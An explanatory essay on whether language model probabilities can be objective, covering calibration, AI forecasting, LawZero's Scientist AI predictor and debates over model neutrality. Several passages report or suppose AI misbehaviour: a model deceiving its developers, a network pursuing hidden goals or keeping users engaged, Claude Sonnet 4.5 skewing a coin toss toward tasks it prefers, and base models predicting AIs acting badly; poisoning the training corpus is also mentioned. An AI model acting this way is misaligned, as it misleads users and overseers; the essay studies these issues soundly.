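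Either forecaster can be miscalibrated on a different set of questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" to 80% of the new questions, and the second forecaster still recognises 90% of the yeses and 90% of the noes. The first forecaster's 0.5 is then 30 points too low. The answer is "yes" to 97% of the questions to which the second forecaster gives 0.9, and to 31% of those to which it gives 0.1. Errors can also cancel. If a model's answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 60% of the time in history and 80% of the time in sport, the model will look calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. So a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

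A claim that a model's probabilities are objective must also specify what they should match. Kalai and Vempala consider a model calibrated to text, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability appear in natural text with that same probability, on average. They show that such a model must generate falsehoods even if everything in the corpus is true. Their example is a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, a fact that nobody could work out from a general rule.

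Suppose half of the documents contain a fact of this kind that appears nowhere else in the corpus. A standard statistical estimate then implies that about half of new documents would contain facts that the corpus lacks. A model calibrated to text must therefore give about half of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so about half of what it generates will be false. In its simplest form, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

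rate of falsehoods ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of facts, H is the number of similar possible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. With half the facts appearing once, perfect calibration, a million falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, the rate is at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

The theorem covers text generated without a prompt, and it assumes that all unseen facts are about equally likely to be true. It gives no reason to expect mistakes about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Each false statement about a lunch would also have a tiny probability, which would warn readers only if they could see the probabilities and not just the generated sentence.

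### How well calibrated are base models?

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is a single token such as "B". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research from 2022 onwards, which found that pretrained models' next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated and that post-training makes them much worse. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were close to its success rates before reinforcement learning and further from them afterwards.

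Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to free-form answers. They tested models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of trivia questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the model and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the confidence was 0.7.

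In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a single word or a full sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the example of the two forecasters, since a model can be calibrated without knowing much.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose that a model's most common answer has a probability of 0.7 on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would lower the average loss by

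0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats per question.

They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Training should find an adjustment that lowers the loss if the network can easily learn it. To learn it, the network must be able to predict, before the first token, how its own answers will divide among the possible meanings. That step is a conjecture, but the experiments support it, since models that could more easily learn to predict their own spread of answers were better calibrated.

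The same explanation accounts for why base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. A model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On a set of school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

These results are the best evidence that token probabilities can carry some information about what is true. But they cover questions with settled answers, and each prompt began with five examples, which presumably led the models to continue with correct answers. The calibration is also an average over many questions. It doesn't mean that a base model would give "heads" a probability of 0.6 in a sentence about the biased coin.

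### What post-training changes

Post-training doesn't always damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on instructions with the usual cross-entropy loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on people's preferences between answers, was much worse calibrated. The loss used in that last stage doesn't reward probabilities that match frequencies.

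*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found another difference between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base model was already well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the way developers test models adds to the problem, because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

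Wagner and Abend argue that much of the reported overconfidence comes from a category error, like mistaking the best single guess about the coin for an estimate of its bias. They are right that a probability near 1 isn't a failed estimate of 0.6, because post-training didn't train the model to make that estimate. But users who take 0.99 as a measure of reliability will still be wrong. The results for base models suggest that token probabilities can serve as confidence after the right kind of training, so the argument doesn't rule out this use in general.

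Some researchers try to recover the calibration that post-training removed. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model's internal states to correct the post-trained model's confidence. Others train models to state their confidence, with mixed results. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a model's average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower. Calibration improved when the researchers first trained the model on confidence levels based on how often it had solved each problem.

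### Are token probabilities a model's credences?

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Tokens aren't propositions, so a next-token probability can't be a credence as it stands. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. For any proposition p, they give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". They do the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The model's credence is then

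cr(p) = assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

If replies that agree have a total probability of 0.45, replies that disagree have 0.15, and evasive replies have 0.40, the credence is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. Leaving out the evasive replies keeps them from lowering the credence, but it also makes the credence depend on a few improbable answers when a model nearly always avoids the question.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so that they can check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. They also accept that the method would fail for a model that can lie.

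On one view, base models don't generally have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. Even if a network's internal states represent the world, pretraining selects them for how well they help to predict text, so a false state that improves the predictions isn't defective. Post-training that rewards truthful answers, or pretraining on text that people selected for its truth, could make truth a standard for those states.

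On this account, the models most likely to have beliefs are post-trained ones, but post-training has distorted their token probabilities. A probability of 0.98 for "yes" could reflect strong confidence or a policy of always giving the likelier answer, and the formula gives the same number in both cases. This ambiguity is a more serious problem for the construction than poor calibration alone, because overconfident people have credences too.

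These credences may also be incoherent. The chain rule makes a model's probabilities for texts consistent with one another, but "Is it the case that p?" and "Is it the case that not p?" are different prefixes, so a model could give "yes" a probability of 0.8 after each without breaking any rule of probability for texts. Someone who paid $0.80 for a $1 bet on p and $0.80 for a $1 bet on not p would be certain to lose $0.60, because exactly one of the bets would pay out.

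Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, hold that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, and that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the experimental techniques for measuring them may not do so accurately, in which case most published figures would be false.

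### Treating token probabilities as measurements

Dixon avoids the question of belief by treating token probabilities as readings from an instrument that needs calibrating. A researcher first lists the possible states of the world and the phrases that express each one. The researcher then calculates each phrase's probability by the chain rule, adds up the probabilities for each state, and fits a correction on cases where the right probabilities are known before testing it on new cases. In the medical example, phrases that express urgency have a total probability of 0.60, but the corrected probability that the patient's condition is urgent might be 0.51.

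Dixon tested the correction on artificial cases in which the exact probabilities of three states could be calculated from the evidence. The experiment used two small OpenAI models, with 240 cases for fitting the correction and 100 for the final test. The corrected probabilities were close to the true ones for both models. Regions meant to contain the true probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94% of the test cases for one model and 90% for the other. Before the correction, the uncertainty in the models' wording was almost uncorrelated with the true uncertainty about the states. The order of the evidence in the prompt still affected the results.

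In another test, a model's phrase probabilities gave the correct state of financial markets for 88.5% of 200 short commentaries, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model wrote out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points. People had checked the reference answers against the evidence available at the time, so the test measures how well the model read the commentaries, not how well it predicted the markets.

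This result seems to conflict with Wagner and Abend's recommendation, and with research from 2023 in which assistants' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Dixon's use of a fixed list of phrases, grouped by meaning, may explain part of the difference. In any case, token probabilities can contain information about events that a written number leaves out. But the artificial cases show that the raw numbers can be badly misleading, and correcting them requires cases with known answers from outside the model. Dixon adds that a new subject needs new validation.

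### Forecasts written in words

The AI systems that forecast real events usually state their probabilities in the text they write. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as a leading model inside a program that uses prompts and tools to guide it through a long research process. The name "AI superforecasters" comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

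The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares such systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

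The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disagrees. Good Judgment supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its main objection is serious. A system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting. In a case involving the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters barely changed their forecast and turned out to be right. Good Judgment also reports that models haven't matched superforecasters in its own work, though it calls the sample small. Its remark that Metaculus's professionals have always led "by a large margin" doesn't fit Wilson's figures for spring and summer 2026.

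These results show that a system built on text prediction can produce good event probabilities. They are much weaker evidence about token probabilities, because the forecasts also depend on post-training, on research and sometimes on other people's forecasts. Suppose that after "The probability of rain is", a model gives the token "70" a probability of 0.4, "65" a probability of 0.35 and "80" a probability of 0.25. If the software picks the most probable token, the forecast is 70%. The 0.4 is only the probability of writing that number, and further training could raise it to 0.99 without changing the forecast.

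## Can training data be relabelled so that predictions track facts rather than assertions?

A language model learns from a mathematical proof, a rumour and an advertisement in the same way, by predicting the text. If developers marked each claim with who made it, a model might learn to estimate whether the claim is true as well as how often people write it. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the most developed plan for doing this, in a proposed system called Scientist AI.

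The central component is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with an ordinary language model, whose token probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue. The mathematics comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They call the predictor disinterested because its training would never reward it for what happens after people receive its predictions. The paper reports no experiments.

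### Recording who said what

The first step is epistemic contextualisation, in which software turns raw text into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a particular source said, where and when. Most text would become communication acts. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society would become a record that its FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false. The method also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is still true that somebody wrote it.

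In the second step, whenever a record shows that a source claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations of the record. A component called the Explainer proposes others, such as the writer's motives. No label marks X as true or false, so the predictor has to assign a probability to X. Training adjusts that probability so that the explanations fit both the records and one another.

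The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the set of n records, the target for X is

Pₙ(X) = P₀(X | Dₙ).

The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how some facts cause others, and it could give more weight to shorter programs. The exact calculation is intractable, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor could still supply next-token probabilities, because "the next word of this text is 'hot'" is itself a statement with a probability. In the earlier tea example, after "The tea was", the probability that the next word is "hot" is 0.7, and the probability that the tea is hot is 2/3. Of the people describing hot tea, 95% continue with "hot", so seeing that word raises the probability that the tea is hot to 2/3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.90. An ordinary language model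 directly gives only the 0.7.

### From a claim to a probability

Suppose X has a prior probability of 0.3, and a source would assert X with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. When the source does assert X, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46.

If the source instead has a 0.9 probability of asserting X when X is true and 0.1 when it is false, the posterior is 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 0.79. The same claim is stronger evidence from this source because the source is nine times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false, compared with twice as likely for the weaker source. The prior also matters. If it were 0.05, the better source would raise the probability only to 0.32.

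The predictor would have to learn these reliability figures from the information about sources in the records. This is straightforward if measurements have settled enough of a source's claims. Suppose we know that 100 statements are true and 100 are false, and the source asserted 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. The figures are then 0.8 and 0.4. Of the source's assertions, 67% were correct, but 0.67 would be the wrong probability for X, because half of the statements in the check were true and only 30% of statements like X are.

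Most questions about politics, history or psychology have few settled claims to check sources against. The predictor must then assume that a source's reliability on one subject carries over to another, or infer reliability from how well sources agree. Agreement is sometimes not enough. If two groups of newspapers contradict each other on every disputed claim, the theory that only the first group is reliable fits the records as well as the theory that only the second is. The predictor then needs its prior or some independent fact to choose between them.

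### When many sources repeat one

Each independent source that asserts X multiplies the odds of X by the probability that it would assert X if X were true, divided by the probability that it would assert X if X were false. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the odds double. A source that would have copied the claim whether or not it was true leaves the odds unchanged.

| Sources asserting X | Probability of X if all are independent | Probability if all copied the first |
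|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.46 |

The predictor therefore has to infer who copied whom. Dates and identical wording can help, but two journalists who rewrite the same press release may leave little trace of their shared source.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that an ordinary model would learn to repeat the sentence unless post-training corrected it. With relabelled data, each repetition would teach the predictor more about the people who make the claim, "without necessarily affecting" whether it agrees with them. But enough repetitions could still persuade it. If each claim were 1% more likely on a flat Earth than on a round one, 1,000 independent claims would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.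 Relabelling protects the predictor only if the predictor also learns that the claims have a common cause, or has strong enough evidence against them.

Bengio gave an example of such a common cause in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said the best explanation of many flat-Earth claims is that the people making them belong to a group with shared false beliefs. Wiblin pointed out that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories too. Bengio agreed, but said that they absorb biases that most of the population shares. Widely shared errors are also harder for Scientist AI, because if nearly every source makes the same mistake and no measurement contradicts it, the simplest explanation of their agreement may be that they are right.

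### Does "X is true" keep its meaning?

The network might use a variable labelled "X is true" to represent something else that explains what people write, such as "most educated people accept X".

Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable labelled as a fact is unlikely to take on a different hidden meaning, because facts usually help to cause what people say. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain a laboratory measurement, a textbook and a news report in another language. A variable with a different meaning would have to fit all that evidence equally well. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. One could test it by querying the predictor about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, or in several languages, and checking whether the answers are consistent.

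The argument is convincing for subjects where measurements and opinion sometimes disagree. If people overestimate how common a disease is and hospital tests reveal the true rate, a variable that tracks opinion will predict the tests badly. In a subject where nearly all the records are communication acts, the records may be the same whether they follow the truth or educated opinion. The predictor would then face a limit like the one Dalla Riva proved for ordinary text, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help it distinguish truth from opinion.

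In the interview, Bengio said that if the method failed in such subjects, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. A predictor that has learned too little should do this, but one that had learned to estimate expert consensus could be confident and wrong. This is part of what AI safety researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. According to the summary of Bengio's talk in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the relabelled data would let people ask what the system believes, but the method doesn't fully solve the problem.

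### An honest predictor can be wrong

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers depend on the prior, the data and the range of models it considers, not on their effects. They accept that an honest predictor can be mistaken. The posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad, there are too few data or none of the models in the range describes the world correctly. The network also only approximates the posterior.

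More computation can bring the network closer to the posterior, but it can't correct errors in the posterior itself. Suppose a source's true reliability figures are 0.8 and 0.4, but the prior and the records support figures of 0.9 and 0.1. A perfectly trained predictor would honestly report a probability of 0.79 for X when the correct probability was 0.46.

Honesty in this sense therefore doesn't make a probability objective in any of the five senses.

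| Sense of "objective" | What an honest predictor would need in addition |
|---|---|
| Matching the world | A good enough prior and enough informative data |
| Fixed by the evidence alone | A prior that the evidence itself determined |
| Agreed on by independent inquirers | Inquirers who start from similar priors and records, or data strong enough to outweigh the differences |
| Recomputable by a public procedure | Published weights, since nobody can calculate the exact posterior |
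| Free of value judgements | Sources and categories that nobody chose on moral or practical grounds |

Honesty comes closest to the last of these, because the predictor would have no stake in the outcome. The relabelling also doesn't require taking a position on moral claims. "Torture is wrong" would enter the data only as something a particular person said, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the predictor would arrive at the moral truth. Fornasiere and colleagues add that human science should not aspire to such extreme objectivity. They think scientists need the interests that shape their questions in order to act responsibly. They want a disinterested machine because they aren't sure that AI can handle that responsibility.

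### Who decides what is verified, and at what cost?

Wiblin suggested that a database of established truths would alarm people trained in the humanities. Bengio replied that some facts are easy to obtain, such as computer-checked proofs and the outputs of programs. Scientific data could enter as observations. These may be noisy or even fraudulent, but a small percentage of errors shouldn't make much difference. Engineers would approve whole sources, such as a database, rather than individual statements. Bengio also said the main purpose of the verified facts is to teach the predictor a format for statements about the world. People could then use that format to ask about politics or psychology.

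This is a good answer for proofs and programs, but other cases require more judgement. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is inferred from many measurements. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both claims are true, but somebody has to decide when a scientific conclusion is settled enough to count as fact, especially since Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories should normally enter the data as communication acts. They say what the relabelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it, so the borderline cases remain open.

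Approving whole sources saves work but can let in many errors at once. If a database has a million entries and 1% are wrong, 10,000 false entries will be labelled as observations. They may do little harm if they are scattered at random, but if they all concern one disease or one country, the predictor could learn something false about it, because they have the same label as the true entries.

Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor towards a particular outcome. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave these attacks out of their analysis. Relabelling gives some protection against planted falsehoods, since a false document would count only as evidence that somebody wrote it. It gives less protection against someone who can influence much of the corpus or the relabelling software.

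Another objection is cost. The theoretical guarantees apply only to a predictor trained from scratch on relabelled data. Bengio expects this to cost about as much as ordinary training, which for a full-scale model means billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Wiblin estimated that using such a predictor to monitor an equally capable existing model would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed. Further training an existing model on relabelled data would be much cheaper but would lose the guarantees.

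The work may also come too late, since leading companies are improving their models quickly. To address this, Bengio proposes building in stages, starting with a predictor that estimates whether another AI system's actions would cause harm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. These are reasons to try the approach, but experiments still need to show whether relabelling makes predictions more accurate.

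### Adding source labels to ordinary training

A simpler method, called metadata conditioning, keeps next-token prediction but puts information about each document, such as its web address, before the text. In the earlier example of the encyclopaedia and the forum, a model given the source can learn a separate word probability for each instead of their mixture, though neither is the probability that a claim is true.

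Including web addresses in training data seems to help models learn. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses did as well on nine tests as one trained on 100 billion without them. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that labels speed up training only when they are detailed, and that a detailed quality score can help. Giving the model both the address and the score brought no lasting benefit.

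*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) replaced the addresses with hashes, strings of characters that identify an address without revealing it. These worked just as well. A model can therefore benefit from labels that show which documents belong together, even if the labels reveal nothing about who published them. It may learn to give more weight to useful sources, though the mechanism is still unknown. This is mildly encouraging for LawZero because it shows that networks can use source labels. But the tests measured general performance, and a model could improve on them by learning each source's style and subjects without learning which sources are truthful.

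Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled. Training with labels made models worse at inferring that structure from a short prompt, plausibly because a model that always sees the label gets less practice at inferring the same information from the text. Scientist AI might have similar trouble with an anonymous document.

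### Which assumptions remain?

Relabelling removes the assumption that how often a claim appears in the corpus indicates whether it is true. A predictor trained on relabelled data could learn that a sentence is very common and almost certainly false.

The approach makes assumptions about reliability and copying easier to examine. A critic can ask why a source is given 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, and can see that switching to the second pair would lower the posterior from 0.79 to 0.46. But a trained network wouldn't store these figures in a list, so the critic would have to ask the predictor how reliable the source is or read the statements the Explainer used.

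Relabelling the data does not remove the need for a prior. If that prior favours short programs, it depends on the choice of programming language, as in Solomonoff's theory. The predictions also still assume Hume's principle that nature is uniform. Bengio and colleagues make this assumption explicit by requiring every future event to depend on a causal mechanism that was already at work in the past.

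Predictions would also still depend on the choice of corpus. Suppose each of 20 independent newspapers asserts X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if it is false, and otherwise denies it. A denial then has a probability of 0.2 if X is true and 0.6 if X is false, so it divides the odds of X by 3. If ten newspapers assert X and ten deny it, a prior probability of 0.3 falls to 0.007. If a filter removes the ten denials, it rises to 0.998 instead. The mathematics can include a model of how records were selected, so a predictor with information about the filter could correct for it. Without that information, the predictor would be wrong about X, even though every remaining record had an accurate label.

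## Should a pretrained model be treated as a neutral predictor or as a value-laden system?

LawZero wants to build a predictor that has no preference about what happens. Some researchers think an ordinary base model already comes close, because pretraining rewards it only for predicting text. Others argue that no model built from selected human writing can be neutral. The two sides often mean different things by "value-laden", which can describe how a model was made, what it contains or how it behaves.

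### Making, content and behaviour

A model is value-laden in how it was made if its developers' moral, political or practical aims shaped what it learned. It is value-laden in its content if it has learned to reproduce values expressed in its training text. It is value-laden in its behaviour if it favours some outcomes over others.

Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a charity trains a model on rainfall records to help poor farmers. A moral aim guided the choice of data, but the records express no values and the model only predicts rain. Now suppose an engineer tests a new computer by training a small model on the files on an old disk, which happen to be a political party's leaflets. The model will produce the party's slogans, although nobody chose the leaflets for their politics and the model has no stake in an election. Finally, suppose a programming error rewards a warehouse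 robot for turning left. The robot will come to favour left turns, although nobody valued them and it has never learned from text.

Base models such as Olmo 3's are clearly value-laden in how they are made, since their developers chose filters, thresholds and mixture weights to serve particular aims. Their content is value-laden too, because people fill the web with advice, sermons and political argument. It is harder to settle whether their behaviour is value-laden.

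### The model as a predictor

A base model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a hero's, because pretraining trains it to predict each character accurately, regardless of which one wins in the story. For this reason, some researchers describe base models as simulators. On what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the model is "like a neutral simulation engine", and any goals belong to the characters in the text. The engine doesn't share those goals, just as the laws of physics don't share the goals of people. A model that is neutral in this sense has no goals of its own, but its characters may not be a fair sample of humanity.

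Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a language model as a predictive model of the world that observes it through a "camera". The camera is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data, from what people put on the internet to how developers scrape, filter and tokenise it. They assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never chooses early tokens to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would have no reason to change the world to make it more predictable.

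They don't conclude that a neutral predictor is safe, because a model that accurately predicts what a malicious AI would write produces malicious text, whether or not it has a malicious goal. They analyze the case in which a language model is a predictor, but they also list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb or an agent that is deceiving its developers.

A prompt can specify that certain text exists, but not that it is true. Suppose 10% of government programmes succeed, and official reports announce success for 95% of the successful ones and 50% of the failures. Someone who wants to know what follows a successful programme might begin the prompt with a report announcing success. But only 0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 17%, of programmes with such a report actually succeeded. An ideal predictor would therefore continue the text mostly with what people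 write after failures that officials have called successes.

Marks and colleagues extend the predictor view to assistants. Under their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. One possibility, at the opposite extreme from the operating system view, is that the network itself is an agent with its own goals and only plays the Assistant. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas in a way that serves a goal no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

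One objection to the simulator view is that a base model learns the mechanics of a corpus rather than those of the world. A newspaper prints the headline above the story, although an editor usually writes it last. A model reading from the top has to predict the headline before the story, so it can't simply re-enact the events that produced the page. It has to use whatever regularities help predict the next token, and many of those concern layout, genre and habits of writing. Hubinger and colleagues' version partly allows for this, because their predictor has to model how the data were collected as well as the world. But even a predictor without goals then depends on which data people chose to collect. Talkie and its modern twin had the same training objective, yet their probabilities for the same texts differ greatly.

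### A test of whether a model favours outcomes

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that separates predicting an outcome from favouring it. In the prompt, a user announces a coin toss and tells the assistant that it will have to solve a problem about dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

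The researchers repeated the test with 50 prompts. They paired each of five tasks the model tended to choose with each of five it tended to avoid, and tested each pair twice, swapping heads and tails. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The base model Anthropic had built it from typically gave each result about 50%.

A fair coin's odds don't justify the post-trained model's answers, so those answers are good evidence that post-training made the model's behaviour value-laden, even when it was completing the user's words. Marks and colleagues also consider a milder explanation. The model may have learned that conversations with this Assistant tend to go the way the Assistant prefers, which would make "heads" a prediction about a kind of story. The base model's 50% is evidence that it had no preference between these tasks,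 but it doesn't rule out preferences about other things.

Tice and colleagues found that base models often predict that an AI in a dilemma will behave badly. A corpus full of stories about dangerous machines is enough to explain this prediction, so it doesn't show that the models favour bad behaviour, just as writing a convincing murderer doesn't show that a novelist favours murder.

### Bias or position?

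Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reject the idea that a model could be neutral. Calling something biased implies that it deviates from a standard. The law sets a standard for software that screens job applicants, but nothing comparable exists for a model that writes a poem or explains a strike. They cite a survey by Ghosh and Wilson, which found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of bias.

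Murray-Rust and colleagues propose asking about a model's positionality instead. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge and means the social position from which a person sees and speaks. Researchers who state their position let readers take it into account and challenge it. On this view, a language model's position builds up in layers, starting with the corpus, then post-training, the developer's standing instructions and the conversation itself. Murray-Rust and colleagues worry that users respond to the text as if somebody were speaking, and trust it too much when it seems to come from no particular position. They don't claim that models are people or that anyone can hold them to account as speakers.

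They also separate the position of a system's creators, the behaviour the creators intend and the behaviour that results. This distinction is useful because knowing what developers value is not enough to predict what their model will do. For example, the C4 blocklist removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language along with offensive text.

Next-token probabilities also depend on a standard, as the reference class problem shows, but the word "bias" is still useful. If someone reports a model's output as the share of American adults who support a policy, they have chosen the actual share as the standard, and a good survey could show that the figure is wrong.

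### Can a model describe every standpoint and hold none?

The opposing argument is that a predictor can describe many standpoints without holding any of them. Neuman (2026) develops this argument in *Justice After Identity*, starting from the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Real people can't forget who they are, but a language model has no class or childhood to forget, and it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approach impartiality by combining identities instead of removing them, and calls the result a "view from everywhere".

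Neuman adds that selected corpora and commercial decisions shape models, which may merely average the opinions in their training text or repeat the universal-sounding language that post-training rewards. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the supposed view from "everywhere" is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address", meaning a particular viewpoint whose origin is obscured.

Each side is partly right. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 90% of the first and 20% of the second support a policy, but the first wrote three-quarters of the relevant text. If the prompt identifies the writer's group, an ideal predictor gives support a probability of 0.9 or 0.2, which describes that group's views without adopting them. If the prompt doesn't identify the group, the predictor gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, although only 55% of people in the two groups support the policy. The predictor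 has to weight the groups somehow, and its weights come from the corpus. Weighting them by population would also be a choice, as would giving extra weight to the people the policy affects most.

Knowing every standpoint also doesn't determine how to combine them. Neuman mentions the economist John Harsanyi's result that people who maximise their expected welfare, with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, will choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Suppose one policy gives three equal groups welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each group 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the second is much better for the worst-off group. A model could describe all three groups perfectly and still provide no neutral reason to choose between maximising the average and protecting the worst-off.

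Models also describe some standpoints badly. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the emotional and moral tone of text from 36 models with that of Twitter messages by two ideological groups. The models' tone differed from that of both groups by more than the partisan divide in the United States. The mismatch and a liberal tendency remained even when the researchers told the models to write from a particular ideological perspective. Newer models may imitate people better, but naming a standpoint in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will describe it accurately.

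Every model has a standpoint, if a standpoint is a particular set of texts, weights and learning assumptions, but that doesn't make every model partisan. An anthology of political speeches reflects an editor's selection and gives some speakers more pages than others, but it isn't an endorsement of any party.

### Measuring values in models

Several studies from 2026 try to measure models' values directly. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They placed the models' answers on the same ten scales as the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The scales measure values such as tradition, power and independence.

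The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. The answers of 11 of the 21 representative models also varied less than those of any national population. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow, idealised "value core", which they attribute to developers training them to be stable and controllable.

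The models' distance from every country is striking, but the comparison of variety is weaker. Each model's spread comes from querying one system many times, while a country's spread comes from questioning many people. One person answering repeatedly would probably also vary less than a nation. The models also include many commercial assistants, such as versions of GPT and Claude, so the results don't show how much of the clustering came from pretraining. A consistent survey answer in favour of independence is some evidence of a preference, but it is only text and doesn't show that a model will act to bring independence about.

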